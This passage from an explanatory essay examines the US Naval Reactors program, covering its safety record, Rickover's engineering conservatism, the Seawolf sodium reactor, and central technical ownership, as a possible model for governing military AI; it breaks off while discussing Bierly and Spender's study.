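# US Naval Reactors: its safety record, technological conservatism, and what both imply for military AI

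## What Naval Reactors is and what its record covers

Naval Reactors is the United States government office responsible for the nuclear reactors that drive the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. It designs the reactors, oversees their construction, writes and enforces their safety rules, trains the sailors who run them and disposes of them when a ship retires. It is also called the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, or "the program". The Department of Energy and the Department of the Navy share it, and *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) describes the arrangement as "central control by a single headquarters organization". At the end of 2025 the Navy operated 69 nuclear-powered submarines and 12 nuclear-powered carriers.

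The program says it has never had a reactor accident, meaning damage to a reactor core or a release of radioactivity that harms people or the environment. That claim is why people cite the program in arguments about how to handle other dangerous technologies, including military AI.

### How the reactor works and how it can fail

All of these ships run on pressurized-water reactors, in which the cooling water is kept under enough pressure that it does not boil. Uranium atoms split in the reactor core and heat the water. Pumps push the hot water around a closed, welded loop to the steam generators, where the heat passes through a metal wall into a second loop at lower pressure. The water in the second loop boils, and the steam spins the turbines that turn the propeller and make the ship's electricity, then condenses and returns to the steam generators. The water in the two loops never mixes,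 which keeps radioactive particles from the first loop out of the steam. Nothing in the cycle needs air, which is what makes it attractive for submarines. The main limit on a submerged patrol is how much food the ship can carry, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's public handbook (2025).

The two most important kinds of failure are loss of cooling and an uncontrolled rise in power. Splitting uranium leaves behind fragments, called fission products, that keep giving off heat after the operators stop the chain reaction, at first at several percent of full power. If a pipe breaks or the pumps fail and nothing removes that heat, the fuel can melt. Power can rise out of control if the control rods, which hold the chain reaction steady by absorbing neutrons, come out too far or too fast. It can then climb faster than the water can remove the heat. A rise in temperature tends to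 push the power back down somewhat, because hotter water is less dense and so is worse at slowing the neutrons that keep the reaction going.

According to *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026), the fuel would release radioactivity into the sea only if the fuel elements melted and the welded boundary around the reactor system also ruptured. But a warship is a hard place to run a reactor. The plant has to survive battle shock and frequent, rapid changes of power, the crew live very close to the core, and no scientists or engineers are on board to help.

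### Rickover's two employers

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, and gave it sole responsibility for developing atomic energy, so the Navy had to go through the commission to get a reactor. Hyman Rickover was then a captain in the Bureau of Ships, the Navy's ship-design organization. He went with a small group to the commission's laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn the basics of reactor technology, then returned to Washington to lobby for a naval program. On August 4, 1948, the Navy set up a Nuclear Power Branch under Rickover. The next year he brokered an agreement between the Navy and the commission to develop two reactor designs, and from then on he answered to both.

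Westinghouse worked on the pressurized-water design, and General Electric worked on one cooled by liquid metal. The first nuclear submarine, USS *Nautilus*, put to sea with the Westinghouse design in January 1955, less than seven years after the branch opened. The second, USS *Seawolf*, used a reactor cooled by liquid metal, and after that experience the Navy stayed with pressurized water.

Rickover ran the program for more than 33 years. He was forced out in 1982, at 82, according to Williams (2026), in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. (Brandon Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, which now houses the program's civilian half.) Until then, much of the program had depended on Rickover's dual appointment. On February 1, 1982, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, with the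 stated aim of "preserving the basic structure, policies, and practices developed for this Program".

The order (Reagan Library, 1982) gives the program one unit in each department and requires the same person to head both. That director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and may be a civilian or a naval officer. An officer is nominated for the rank of admiral. The term is eight years unless the two secretaries agree to shorten or extend it. Frank Bowman and Kirkland Donald each served eight years, while John Richardson served only three. The director reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, and can go straight to either secretary.

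The director's powers cover research, design, construction, testing, operating procedures, overhaul, refueling and what the order calls "ultimate disposition". People in the program call this cradle-to-grave responsibility. The director also has a say in choosing and assigning the people who run the plants, and is responsible for "prescribing and enforcing standards and regulations" for reactor safety and radiation. This last power is unusual because it makes one office both the engineer and the regulator of the Navy's reactors. Companies own civilian reactors, and a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, regulates them.

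Congress later put the arrangement into statute in 50 U.S.C. 2406 (*Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*), which gave the director a post in the National Nuclear Security Administration with all the functions in Reagan's order. The statute also kept the order in force "until changed by law", so a later president cannot simply revoke it. The full order appears in the notes to 50 U.S.C. 2511 in the U.S. Code (2023). In December 2025 Congress enacted the same protection as 10 U.S.C. 6102 (*Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025). The *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) now cites 2406 and 6102 as the program's legal basis, while older documents cite 2511.

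### The parts of the program

A small headquarters in Washington makes all the major technical decisions and keeps its own representatives at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors to watch the work.

The Naval Nuclear Laboratory has more than 8,000 staff at four sites. The government owns the sites, and a contractor, Fluor Marine Propulsion, operates them. Bettis in Pennsylvania and Knolls in New York do research and engineering only on naval propulsion. The Kesselring Site, also in New York, runs a prototype, a full-scale propulsion plant on land where engineers test new designs and sailors learn to operate a reactor before they go to sea. The fourth site, in Idaho, receives spent fuel and examines it for unexpected corrosion or wear, so that engineers can compare how a core performed in service with their predictions.

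Another contractor, Bechtel Plant Machinery, buys the heavy components, which can take suppliers four to eight years to make. Two private shipyards build the ships and, with four public yards, overhaul, refuel and retire them. The six yards employ about 70,000 people. Officers and enlisted sailors study theory for 24 weeks at the program's schools in Charleston, South Carolina. They then train for another 24 weeks on a working reactor, either at the prototype or on a moored training ship, which is a retired submarine. They leave as watchstanders, qualified to operate part of a plant during a shift. More than 158,000 people have qualified since the 1950s.

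The program's responsibility extends to disposing of its retired reactors. In April 2026 its current director, Admiral William Houston, told the Senate that the Idaho plant built to develop *Nautilus* was gone and its site cleared, after more than 75 years in the program's care (Houston 2026, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*). By the end of 2025 the program had also shipped 145 defueled reactor compartments, cut whole from retired ships, to the Hanford Site in Washington State for burial.

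### The record

The program measures its experience in reactor-years, each equal to one reactor in service for one year. As of December 2024 it was operating 97 reactors and had passed 7,600 reactor-years and 177 million miles. Houston (2026), in *Access anywhere, anytime*, put the mileage above 179 million in April 2026, and Williams repeated that figure in July. Newer counts of reactor-years are harder to find. The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years* includes a Navy summary with more than 7,700 reactor-years across 273 reactors, an average of about 28 years each, but the Texas newspaper article is undated. Ninety-seven reactors add nearly 100 reactor-years annually, so the total at the end of 2026 is probably 7,800 or slightly more.

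Reactor-years are a more useful measure than miles traveled, because a reactor can overheat while its ship is docked and the prototypes on land don't move.

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program wrote in 2025 that it had never had a reactor accident of any kind, and that none of its releases of radioactivity had ever harmed people or the environment. Officials do not always word the claim this way. Williams wrote that "no American vessel has ever experienced a reactor accident, nor any radioactive release," followed by the condition "that has harmed human health or the environment". This claim is weaker because it covers only vessels, not the prototypes on land, and because its punctuation lets the condition about harm apply to accidents as well as releases. A damaged core that did no such harm would not contradict it. Williams was writing a tribute to Rickover and may have intended no difference,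 but the 2025 claim is the one worth testing because it is stronger.

The Navy's nuclear-powered ships and their support facilities release small amounts of radioactivity. The program watches most closely for cobalt-60, which forms when bits of metal worn from the pipes pass through the core. Cobalt-60 is part of what the program reports as long-lived gamma radioactivity. Mueller and colleagues put the yearly release of that kind within 12 miles of shore at less than 0.002 curie since 1971, which is less than the natural radioactivity in the seawater that one submarine displaces in harbor. Farther out, it has been at most 0.4 curie a year since 1973. Those figures exclude tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that gives off much weaker radiation. The fleet and its bases release more tritium, though always less than 200 curies a year, and nearly all of it more than 12 miles out at sea. Carbon-14,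 another weak emitter, adds less than 100 curies a year. These are the Navy's own measurements, but an Energy Department laboratory checks samples every year, and past surveys by the Environmental Protection Agency agreed with them.

The record does not cover the ships themselves either. The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, USS *Thresher* in April 1963 and USS *Scorpion* in May 1968, both in the Atlantic in more than 8,000 feet of water. Teams have surveyed the wrecks several times, most recently in 1998. They found low levels of cobalt-60 in the sediment, which came from the cooling systems, but no sign that anything had escaped from the fuel. The program evidently counts neither loss as a reactor accident.

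*Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) reports that nobody in the program has ever exceeded the federal lifetime limit on radiation dose. In 1967 the program set itself a stricter annual limit of 5 rem (a unit of dose), 27 years before that became the federal rule. The paper reports that nobody has exceeded the annual limit since 1969, which suggests that somebody did in the first two years.

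### Theories of accidents, and opaque AI

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that seemed to run hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than expected. These became known as high-reliability organizations. The examples they studied included air traffic control and the flight decks of nuclear-powered carriers, but not the Navy's reactors. They attributed the low number of accidents to how people worked, including constant training, overlapping checks and a readiness to let junior people halt an operation. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant, argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.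 In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled one, a failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Nuclear plants were the leading example for this view, known as normal accident theory. The Navy's record appears to count against it, although an accident could be inevitable and not have happened yet.

Opaque AI is trained AI whose behavior nobody can fully explain or predict by inspecting the system. The main example is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers can read every number inside them and still not know what they will do in a new situation.

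The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program attributes its success to "strong central technical leadership, thorough training, conservatism in design and operating practices" and a general insistence on excellence. All of these have been present together since the early days, in one office and on one family of reactors, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the safety record, or whether something else did. Whether an armed force can preserve that cause when the technology is opaque AI depends heavily on what the cause was. Drill and discipline might carry over to a machine that nobody fully understands, but much less will carry over if the reactors were safe because engineers understood them in detail.

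## The view that refusing unproven technology made the reactors safe

The simplest explanation of the safety record is that Rickover and his successors kept risky technology off their ships. This policy, called technological conservatism, means using only designs, materials and procedures that have worked in tests or service, with wide safety margins. *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990) reprints a list of engineering principles that Rickover gave Congress's Joint Economic Committee in 1982. The list opens with a warning against committing ships and crews to "highly developmental and untried systems and concepts".

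The main argument for refusing unproven technology is that it reduces surprises. Reactor accidents tend to start with something the designers did not expect, such as a pipe that corrodes too fast or a core that responds oddly to a change of load. If a part has already run for years under similar conditions, its designers have probably seen most of its faults. But the program lists conservatism as only one cause of its success, so support for calling it the main cause has to come from the details of what the engineers did.

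### The practices

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program describes its reactors as small, fairly simple and stable enough to get through ordinary transients (temporary disturbances, such as a sudden change of speed) without immediate action by the operators. Much of this stability comes from how the cooling water's temperature affects the chain reaction. When the ship speeds up, its turbines draw more steam, which takes more heat out of the water in the reactor loop. The water returns to the core cooler, and the reactor's power rises until it matches the new demand. The reverse happens when the ship slows down. Rickover argued that a stable plant leaves its operators better able to respond to unusual transients. He also wanted systems simple enough for people to control directly, with little automation.

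This kind of stability helps against a runaway rise in power but not against loss of cooling. Rickover assumed equipment would fail, so he relied on redundancy, meaning enough duplicate equipment that a failure would not harm the ship or crew.

The fuel elements are designed to hold in all their fission products even when an explosion shakes the ship. According to the program, none of these products ever enter the cooling water. Containing them matters more on a submarine than in a power station, because the crew lives beside the reactor and may have to repair the plant at sea.

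A safety margin is the gap between the load engineers expect a part to bear and the load at which it fails. Rickover accepted only materials with a record in the same kind of use. Where he could, he picked the ones that left the most room for mistakes in buying, making and maintaining them. Suppliers had to put critical parts through accelerated life tests, which wear a part out quickly to find its weaknesses. Outsiders cannot check how wide the margins are. Hewlett and Duncan, historians for the Atomic Energy Commission, had complete access to the program's files, but secrecy rules kept the engineering detail out of their book, *Nuclear Navy* (1974).

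Rickover also wanted every new reactor design to run first in a prototype on land. Westinghouse built the prototype for *Nautilus* in the Idaho desert, inside a submarine hull surrounded by a 300,000-gallon tank of water that stood in for the sea. In June 1953 its crew simulated a submerged crossing of the Atlantic, plotting their progress on charts. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* reports that the first sixty hours went well, but then a condenser tube began to leak. The control for one of the steam generators failed, its water level dropped and the reactor's power became erratic. While people argued about whether to shut down, the crew cut the power to half and restored the water level. The program's own handbook calls this a successful 96-hour run at full power. That description omits the faults, which are the best argument for prototypes because they appeared in Idaho,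 where a shutdown would have endangered nobody, rather than in the middle of the Atlantic.

Changes from one class of ship to the next were usually modest. The *Skipjack* class of the late 1950s was much faster underwater than *Nautilus*, but its reactor was an improved version of the one in *Nautilus* and produced about the same power. Much of the extra speed came from a whale-shaped hull, which the Navy had already tested on *Albacore*, an unarmed submarine that ran on batteries. The Navy then used the *Skipjack* reactor in many other submarines.

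This policy can keep old designs useful for a long time. Houston told the Senate in April 2026 that the program had recently refueled two attack submarines, USS *Cheyenne* and USS *Hampton*, with reactor cores that had been in storage for several decades. A program that redesigned its reactors every few years would have had little use for cores that old. But nobody had refueled a submarine of that class for nearly 15 years, and Houston credited the success to "deep technical knowledge" as well as proven principles. The Navy's planned nuclear-powered battleship will probably also use a reactor design already in service on carriers.

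### The sodium reactor in USS *Seawolf*

In 1949 Rickover had not yet committed to water, and his staff were studying reactors cooled by water, liquid metal and gas. By the summer of 1950 they had dropped gas as an immediate goal, but Rickover continued work on the other two in parallel until he had solid engineering data against one of them. He accepted that this probably meant building a submarine for each.

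Water was the first choice of coolant, with sodium as the back-up. Atomic Insights' *Pressurized Water* explains that engineers had long worked with high pressure in steam and chemical plants and had well-developed codes for building pressure vessels. But Hewlett and Duncan report that Rickover's staff were surprised by how little anyone knew about the way hot water corrodes metals and carries dissolved material around a loop. Much of their early research consisted of measurements simple enough for a college laboratory.

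Liquid sodium carries heat very well. It allowed a plant to run hotter than a water-cooled one, with more efficient steam machinery and without high pressure. But it had serious drawbacks. Neutrons turn some of the sodium into radioactive sodium-24, which emits powerful gamma rays and has a half-life of about 15 hours. The whole reactor loop therefore needed shielding, and nobody could enter the reactor compartment for repairs until many hours after a shutdown. Sodium is also solid at room temperature, so the pipes needed heaters to keep it from freezing.

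Sodium's worst drawback is that it reacts violently with water, and a steam generator has to pass heat from one to the other through a metal wall. General Electric's engineers gave the steam generators double-walled tubes with mercury between the walls. Mercury in the sodium, or steam in the mercury, meant that a wall had leaked.

The sodium prototype, at West Milton in New York, was ready in the spring of 1955, about two years after the water-cooled one. In June it ran at full power for the equivalent of more than 2,000 miles. In July the engineers found traces of mercury in the sodium. By the end of the summer they had also found leaks in the superheaters, which raise the temperature of the steam after it leaves the steam generators. They could bypass the superheaters and accept less power, but a submarine could not do without its steam generators. The engineers took until January 1956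 to plug the leaks and run both steam loops again.

By then *Seawolf* was afloat, and the schedule left no time to change its equipment before its first trials. The ship's plant used an alloy of sodium and potassium in place of the mercury. During a full-power test in August 1956, the alloy leaked and worsened corrosion in the steam system, causing two cracks in the steam piping and a leak in a superheater. In November Rickover told the Atomic Energy Commission that he would replace the reactor with a water-cooled one. *Seawolf* still went to sea in early 1957, with makeshift repairs and reduced power, and kept its sodium plant for nearly two years.

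The plant worked better in that time than its history suggests. *Seawolf* covered more than 71,000 miles on sodium, farther than *Nautilus* went on its first core, and in 1958 it stayed submerged for a record 60 days. Its conversion to a pressurized-water reactor began that November, according to NR-HA, a website on the history of naval reactors, and the Navy dumped the old reactor at sea in 1959. Every American nuclear warship since then has used pressurized water, while the Soviet navy later built submarines with liquid-metal reactors.

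People who credit conservatism for the safety record can fairly point to Rickover's decision to give up sodium reactors, which he made despite having a working ship, a large investment and a contractor that believed in sodium. But his stated reasons were mainly practical. He wrote that sodium plants were "expensive to build, complex to operate", liable to long shutdowns after small faults and slow to repair. He did not list the danger of a reactor accident. A submarine that loses power underwater is also in danger, but the program's safety record does not count that kind of danger. One ship running for less than two years also cannot show whether a fleet of sodium reactors would have had an accident.

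The order of events also fits this view poorly. In his 1982 list, Rickover warned against sending crews to sea with untried systems. Yet in 1957 a crew took *Seawolf* to sea with a kind of plant that had leaked in both the prototype and the ship, and that Rickover had already decided to replace. The warning looks more like a lesson he drew from *Seawolf* than a rule he followed at the time. He was also able to reject sodium because the water-cooled reactor in *Nautilus* had succeeded. Hewlett and Duncan think that if it had failed, he would have had to solve the sodium plant's steam generator problems. So he could choose the safer-looking technology only because he had paid to develop both.

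### Was the program conservative?

A stronger objection is that the program was radical when it began. No reactor anywhere was producing useful amounts of power in 1948. That year the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who chaired the commission's main advisory committee, thought a test reactor was possible in five years, a shipboard reactor in ten and nuclear-powered combat ships in fifteen. Many officials and scientists at the commission wanted more data before designing a power reactor, but Rickover thought the scientists already knew enough. Hewlett and Duncan say the evidence for this was far from conclusive and call his judgment almost intuitive. He set himself a target date of January 1, 1955, to have a submarine ready to leave the building yard.

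The usual method was sequential. Engineers would first build a test reactor with its parts spread out, so that they could watch and change each one, and then a propulsion plant for an experimental vessel. They would put the design into a warship only after years of operation. Rickover skipped the spread-out test reactor and had the prototype built in the shape needed to fit a submarine. He also started on the submarine before the prototype was finished. Hewlett and Duncan call this concurrent development.

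Officers in the Bureau of Ships' ship design division objected. They wanted the prototype to run successfully for four months before they began the submarine's contract design, so the submarine would have been finished in September 1956 at the earliest. When their chief supported Rickover's date, they drew up two schedules. One met the date but required signing a contract with the shipbuilder five months before the prototype was due to run. They preferred the other, which kept the steps in order and finished the submarine in June 1955. Rickover won the argument that July, although the cautious plan would have delayed the submarine by only five months on paper. A Navy board also proposed making the first ship an unarmed test vehicle. Rickover wanted a combat submarine, and a more senior board restored the torpedo tubes.

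Hewlett and Duncan describe the design division's plan as "a conservative, evolutionary approach", but these cautious engineers lost the argument. Electric Boat began building *Nautilus* in August 1951, 19 months before the prototype reactor first sustained a chain reaction.

The best reply is that Rickover risked money and his own career, but not the crew. He was betting that a small, powerful reactor that sailors could run was physically possible. If he had been wrong, the prototype would have shown it, and the Navy would have been left with a useless hull. The prototype reached full power in June 1953 and *Nautilus* did not sail until January 1955, so the engineers had about a year and a half to find faults on land. This reply seems right to me about *Nautilus*, but it fits *Seawolf* badly, because that ship sailed even though its prototype had revealed the faults.

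The program has also kept changing its reactors. The first core in *Nautilus* lasted 62,000 miles, the second 90,000 and the third 140,000, and the third cost less to make than the first. Modern cores last more than a million miles. The early gains came from better zirconium alloys, better mechanical design and burnable poisons, which absorb neutrons while the core is fresh and disappear as the fuel runs down. *Enterprise*, the first nuclear carrier, needed eight reactors, and its original cores lasted three years. Later carriers get more power from two reactors and go more than 20 years between refuelings. Virginia-class submarines should not need refueling in their planned 33 years of service.

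These are large changes, but the engineers made them in steps and within one family of reactors. The Navy also built five one-of-a-kind submarines, beginning with *Triton* and *Halibut*, to try out different reactors, turbines and ways of driving the propeller. One idea was electric drive, in which the turbines generate electricity and a motor turns the propeller.

Electric drive is now returning in the Columbia class, the next generation of ballistic missile submarines. The reactor for these ships has been in development for more than two decades, and its core should last the ship's life of more than 40 years. Despite this long development, construction of the first ship began in fiscal year 2021, before design and testing were complete. In April 2026 Houston said that engineers were still testing the electric drive at a site in Philadelphia, and that the last of the reactor design and safety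 analysis would finish under the fiscal 2027 budget. The cores were already going into serial production. Unlike in 1951, the program has decades of experience with the type of reactor it is building. A failed electric motor could leave the submarine stranded, but it would not by itself damage the core.

The program has also loosened its practice on prototypes. Rickover's list called for a land prototype of the same design as each new shipboard plant. The program now runs one land prototype and supports seven classes of ship, so it cannot be running a full copy of each design. The idea of skipping the prototype for some plants goes back to at least 1955, when the Knolls laboratory was struggling with a new submarine plant. David Leighton, one of Rickover's project officers, thought Bettis could probably build it without a prototype, in less time and at less cost than Knolls. Skipping the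 prototype is less risky when the new plant closely resembles an old one.

### What conservatism cost

Developing the *Nautilus* prototype cost $47 million, and the equipment at the site cost another $24 million. A research reactor the commission built a few miles away cost $18 million, with about a third as much spent on development, but it did not have to be compact, rugged or able to produce useful power. Rickover also spent heavily to correct finished work. The foreword to Duncan's book, by a former submarine officer, describes Rickover tearing out completed installations on suspicion of a fault.

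Still, development cost little by the Navy's standards. Hewlett and Duncan calculate that the propulsion machinery for the first thirty nuclear ships cost about a fifth of what the Navy spent on shipbuilding and conversion in fiscal 1962. Critics in the 1960s complained more about the price of nuclear surface ships and the skilled crews they needed. Those complaints were about nuclear power itself, so a less cautious program might have faced them too.

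Delay is harder to measure. *Nautilus* went to sea less than seven years after Rickover's branch opened, while the Columbia reactor has taken about three times as long despite the program's added experience. Caution probably explains only part of the difference, because a core that must last 40 years is harder to prove than one that lasted two. The choice of water contributed more clearly to an earlier delay. The Knolls laboratory had specialized in sodium, and its inexperience with water slowed its work on the reactors for *Triton*, a submarine meant to carry radar and warn the fleet of attack. By the time *Triton* sailed in 1959, advances in radar had made it unnecessary.

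The most serious charge is that the program shut out rival designs. Critics in the Navy and the Defense Department accused it of failing to produce a small, light and cheap reactor, and found it implausible that no design better than pressurized water had emerged. In 1955 General Electric proposed to work with a shipyard and a firm of naval architects to study reactors for surface ships, and to build its own nuclear facilities at no cost to the government. Rickover attacked the plan as "political". He also objected on technical grounds that it treated the reactor as just another component to be developed later.

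Duncan defends the program by describing the drawbacks of the alternatives. Gas-cooled reactors needed fuel of impossibly high integrity. Liquid metal coolant was corrosive and highly radioactive. Organic coolants, which are related to oil, broke down under radiation into a tar-like substance that fouled the surfaces that carried heat. Builders could make nuclear ships smaller and cheaper, but only by giving up things like shielding, spare parts and living space.

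Duncan also points out that other navies and civilian power companies around the world chose pressurized water, but this is weaker evidence because the program helped cause that choice. Rickover's group built Shippingport, the first full-scale civilian nuclear power station in the United States, and trained many of the engineers and suppliers who built later ones. Hewlett and Duncan say that without Shippingport and *Nautilus*, water-cooled reactors might not have dominated American reactor development in the following decade. Duncan concedes that a new type would now need very large advantages to overcome the money already invested in water. Water's lead may therefore come partly from having been first. Both books are also official histories, sponsored by the agencies that housed the program, so readers mostly get the critics' arguments as retold by the program's defenders.

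This history shows that rival designs remained unproven partly because of the program's own choices, since a design that nobody funds stays unproven. It does not show that a rival reactor would have been as safe. Hewlett and Duncan write that whether a new reactor system can be made practical is "largely a matter of judgment", and for more than three decades that judgment was Rickover's. A rule against unproven technology would not account for both of his main choices, because he backed water in 1950 on thin evidence and rejected sodium in 1956 when a sodium-cooled ship was already working.

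## The view that central technical ownership made the reactors safe

A second explanation attributes the safety record mostly to the organization that judged which technology to trust. The central idea is technical ownership, which means that named people inside the organization understand a system in detail and are personally responsible for it from design to disposal.

On March 28, 1979, a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. It was a pressurized-water reactor, like the Navy's, so the choice of coolant cannot be the whole reason the Navy had avoided such an accident. Two months later a House subcommittee asked Rickover how his program kept its reactors safe. Rickover (1979), in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, declined to judge the accident before all the facts were in, and warned that naval and civilian plants differed significantly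 in design and operation. But he thought the facts released so far supported his own principles, and most of his statement was about who makes the technical decisions, who answers for them and who runs the plant.

Rickover's testimony is hard to use as support for any single cause, though. He told the subcommittee that trying to pick out one aspect of the program as the key "will not work". An admiral whose conventional ships kept breaking down had once asked him for one of his procedures, for identifying faulty equipment, and still had the problem after getting it. In the same statement, Rickover said that conservative engineering was why his reactors were safe, and that training was at least as important as anything else.

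Someone who favors the ownership explanation can accept all this and still argue that ownership comes first, because it keeps the other practices from decaying. Wide safety margins cost money, and they tend to shrink unless somebody with authority remembers what they are for. Rickover had his own staff approve the curriculum at the Navy's nuclear school so that nobody who misunderstood the program's overall goals could lower the standards.

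### How the office works

The headquarters is small for what it controls. In 2003 it had about 380 people, roughly half of them engineers, and was responsible for 103 reactors and more than 900 suppliers. Its engineers approve nearly every detail of design and procedure. A new technical requirement usually starts in talks between headquarters and one of the contractor-run laboratories. The laboratory drafts it, every headquarters group whose work it affects reviews the draft, and the laboratory must resolve their comments. Once headquarters issues the requirement, departing from it usually requires written approval. Program officials said in 2003 that the default answer to a waiver request was no. If a request showed that a requirement was too narrow, they preferred to rewrite the requirement for everyone.

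This arrangement needs government engineers who know as much as the contractors, because a customer who knows less has to take the contractor's word. Rickover dismissed the belief that a management degree qualifies someone to run any program, "including the presidency, Congress, or the Vatican". He said he took good engineers and made them managers. By 2003 all managers outside the finance group had technical training, and so did the public affairs officer. Naval officers at headquarters wear civilian clothes so that a captain cannot use rank to win an argument about materials with an ensign who knows more.

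Each part of the work also needs a person who answers for it. Rickover told the subcommittee that the program would have failed if one person had run research, another construction, another training and another repair, as was typical in government. He compared that arrangement to Thomas Nast's cartoon of the Tweed Ring, the corrupt politicians who ran New York in the 1860s, standing in a circle with each man pointing at his neighbor. A few months later he made the same argument in a magazine for federal managers. Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* reprints the article, and its first two rules are ownership and responsibility. Rickover wrote that "shared responsibility means that no one is responsible" and that people who see a job as a stepping stone will neglect its long-term consequences.

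Headquarters has its own representatives at the major sites, so it does not rely on the yards and laboratories to report on themselves. The representatives report directly to the director and can stop a job they think is unsafe. If a representative orders a training reactor shut down, the contractor cannot restart it until the director personally agrees that the fault has been dealt with. The program says such orders are rare because the sites would rather stop the work themselves than have a representative do it.

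Each shipyard assesses its own work, and the local field office reviews that assessment. A team from headquarters then reviews both and inspects the yard. Most of the inspectors are the engineers who wrote the requirements, not professional auditors, so they see which of their rules work in practice.

The head of Naval Reactors receives many written reports. In 1979 the field offices, certain contractor managers and the senior naval officer at each prototype all had to write to Rickover every week. The captain of every nuclear ship wrote to him periodically about propulsion plant problems and crew training. Rickover wanted these reports to state in plain English the problem, the action under way and any help the writer needed. He regarded "management information systems" as a way for managers to avoid the drudgery of finding out what was going on.

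The director also serves long enough to deal with some of the results of his decisions. In May 2024 Houston told the Senate that he was in the first year of an eight-year term. That is still much shorter than the 33 or 40 years a reactor core is meant to last, so the program has to rely on its staff for much of its institutional memory. In 1979 about a quarter of the headquarters engineers had been in the program for more than 20 years. Rickover also insisted on written records of decisions so that engineers could look up the reasons for a choice long after the people who made it had left.

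Finally, one director is responsible for design, operation and regulation. In *Statement of Admiral Frank L. Bowman* (2000), Bowman, the program's director from 1996 to 2004, called it "a centrally managed, single-purpose organization". This structure lets engineers apply what they learn from one plant directly to the manuals and designs for the rest. The engineers who designed a plant also help decide how to train its operators.

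Technical ownership can mean removing protection. The land prototype for *Nautilus* at first had so many safety interlocks (devices that automatically shut a reactor down or block an unsafe action) that it could not keep running. Rickover disabled some of them. Under a simple rule of caution, he would have kept them all, and the reactor would have been safe but useless. Deciding which ones to disable took someone who understood the plant well enough to know what each protected against. Central technical ownership depends on this kind of understanding being possible.

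### From one ship's report to a new rule

The program has publicly detailed few of its operating problems. Its officials outlined one from 2003 and described how such problems are normally reported.

The process begins when someone notices something odd. The program trains captains not to assume that it is harmless or that headquarters already knows about it. Reports of a problem on a ship in a yard go to more than one person at headquarters, the yard's managers, the local field office and probably the main contractor. The overlap is deliberate. People at each place try to be the first to pass on the news, which makes it hard for anyone to withhold it.

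Headquarters then decides whether the ship can keep operating its plant as before. In the 2003 case, the trouble was in a particular circuit in one set of equipment. Engineers evaluated it for about 36 hours, and the program then restricted how crews could operate their plants. It also had people work overtime on a permanent change to the equipment so that it could lift the restriction. The officials did not say what the circuit did or how many ships had it, so outsiders cannot judge how dangerous the fault was.

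The case does illustrate why central ownership can be fast. One office could judge the fault, change the operating rules and order the redesign. At a civilian plant, the same work might involve the plant's owner, the manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, each with its own engineers and lawyers. When there is too little time for a full study, headquarters can impose a limit that may prove stricter than necessary and relax it later.

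Sending so many decisions through so few people risks a bottleneck. The program manages this by tracking every letter that needs a reply and handling urgent problems in the fleet first, though other questions can wait a long time. This may work only because the program is a manageable size. It has about a hundred reactors, nearly all of them variations on one type, and their designs change slowly.

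### Bad news and dissent

Central control can also go badly wrong if the people at the center do not hear about problems. In February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. That October the House Science Committee asked several organizations with good safety records what NASA could learn from them. In *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*, Bowman (2003) told the committee that Naval Reactors expected people at every level to raise concerns, and that it investigated even gut feelings. He wanted to find problems before anything failed.

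Bowman also described himself as the director and the chief safety officer. According to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, he said that he learned of safety issues as they happened, with no layers of management to filter them. The program treats safety as part of every engineer's job. *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003), a joint study by NASA and the Navy, concluded that the program did not need a separate safety office. The argument against a separate office is that engineers may leave safety to its specialists, who may know too little about the design to spot a fault.

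Bowman's officials said he often refused to believe them when they reported that everyone agreed on an issue. This is a sensible habit for a director with so much power, because subordinates may keep quiet to please him. But the officials also said the minority opinions that reached him were mostly about very minor differences. The engineers may have argued until they found the right answer, or they may have thought alike, since the program hires most of its staff straight from college and trains them in its own methods. Someone with a fundamentally different idea about reactors might never join, or might not stay.

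All of this testimony comes from people describing their own organization to Congress or to a safety board, and none of them named a case in which a junior engineer's objection overturned a director's decision. The files may well contain such cases. Without them, the testimony is better evidence of what the program asks of its staff than of what they do when the schedule is tight.

### Bierly and Spender's study of the submarine

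There is little academic work on this question. The best-known study is Paul Bierly and J. C. Spender's *Culture and High Reliability Organizations*, published in the *Journal of Management* in 1995. They wanted to know how a nuclear submarine could run so safely when it looks like just the kind of system that should have serious accidents. They applied existing theories of accidents to this single case, using their own experience and published histories.

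They took up a puzzle from Perrow's normal accident theory. A complex system needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs everyone to follow orders and set procedures exactly. Perrow thought an organization could not do both at once. The problem is acute on a submarine because headquarters writes the procedures but may be thousands of miles away and out of contact when something breaks.

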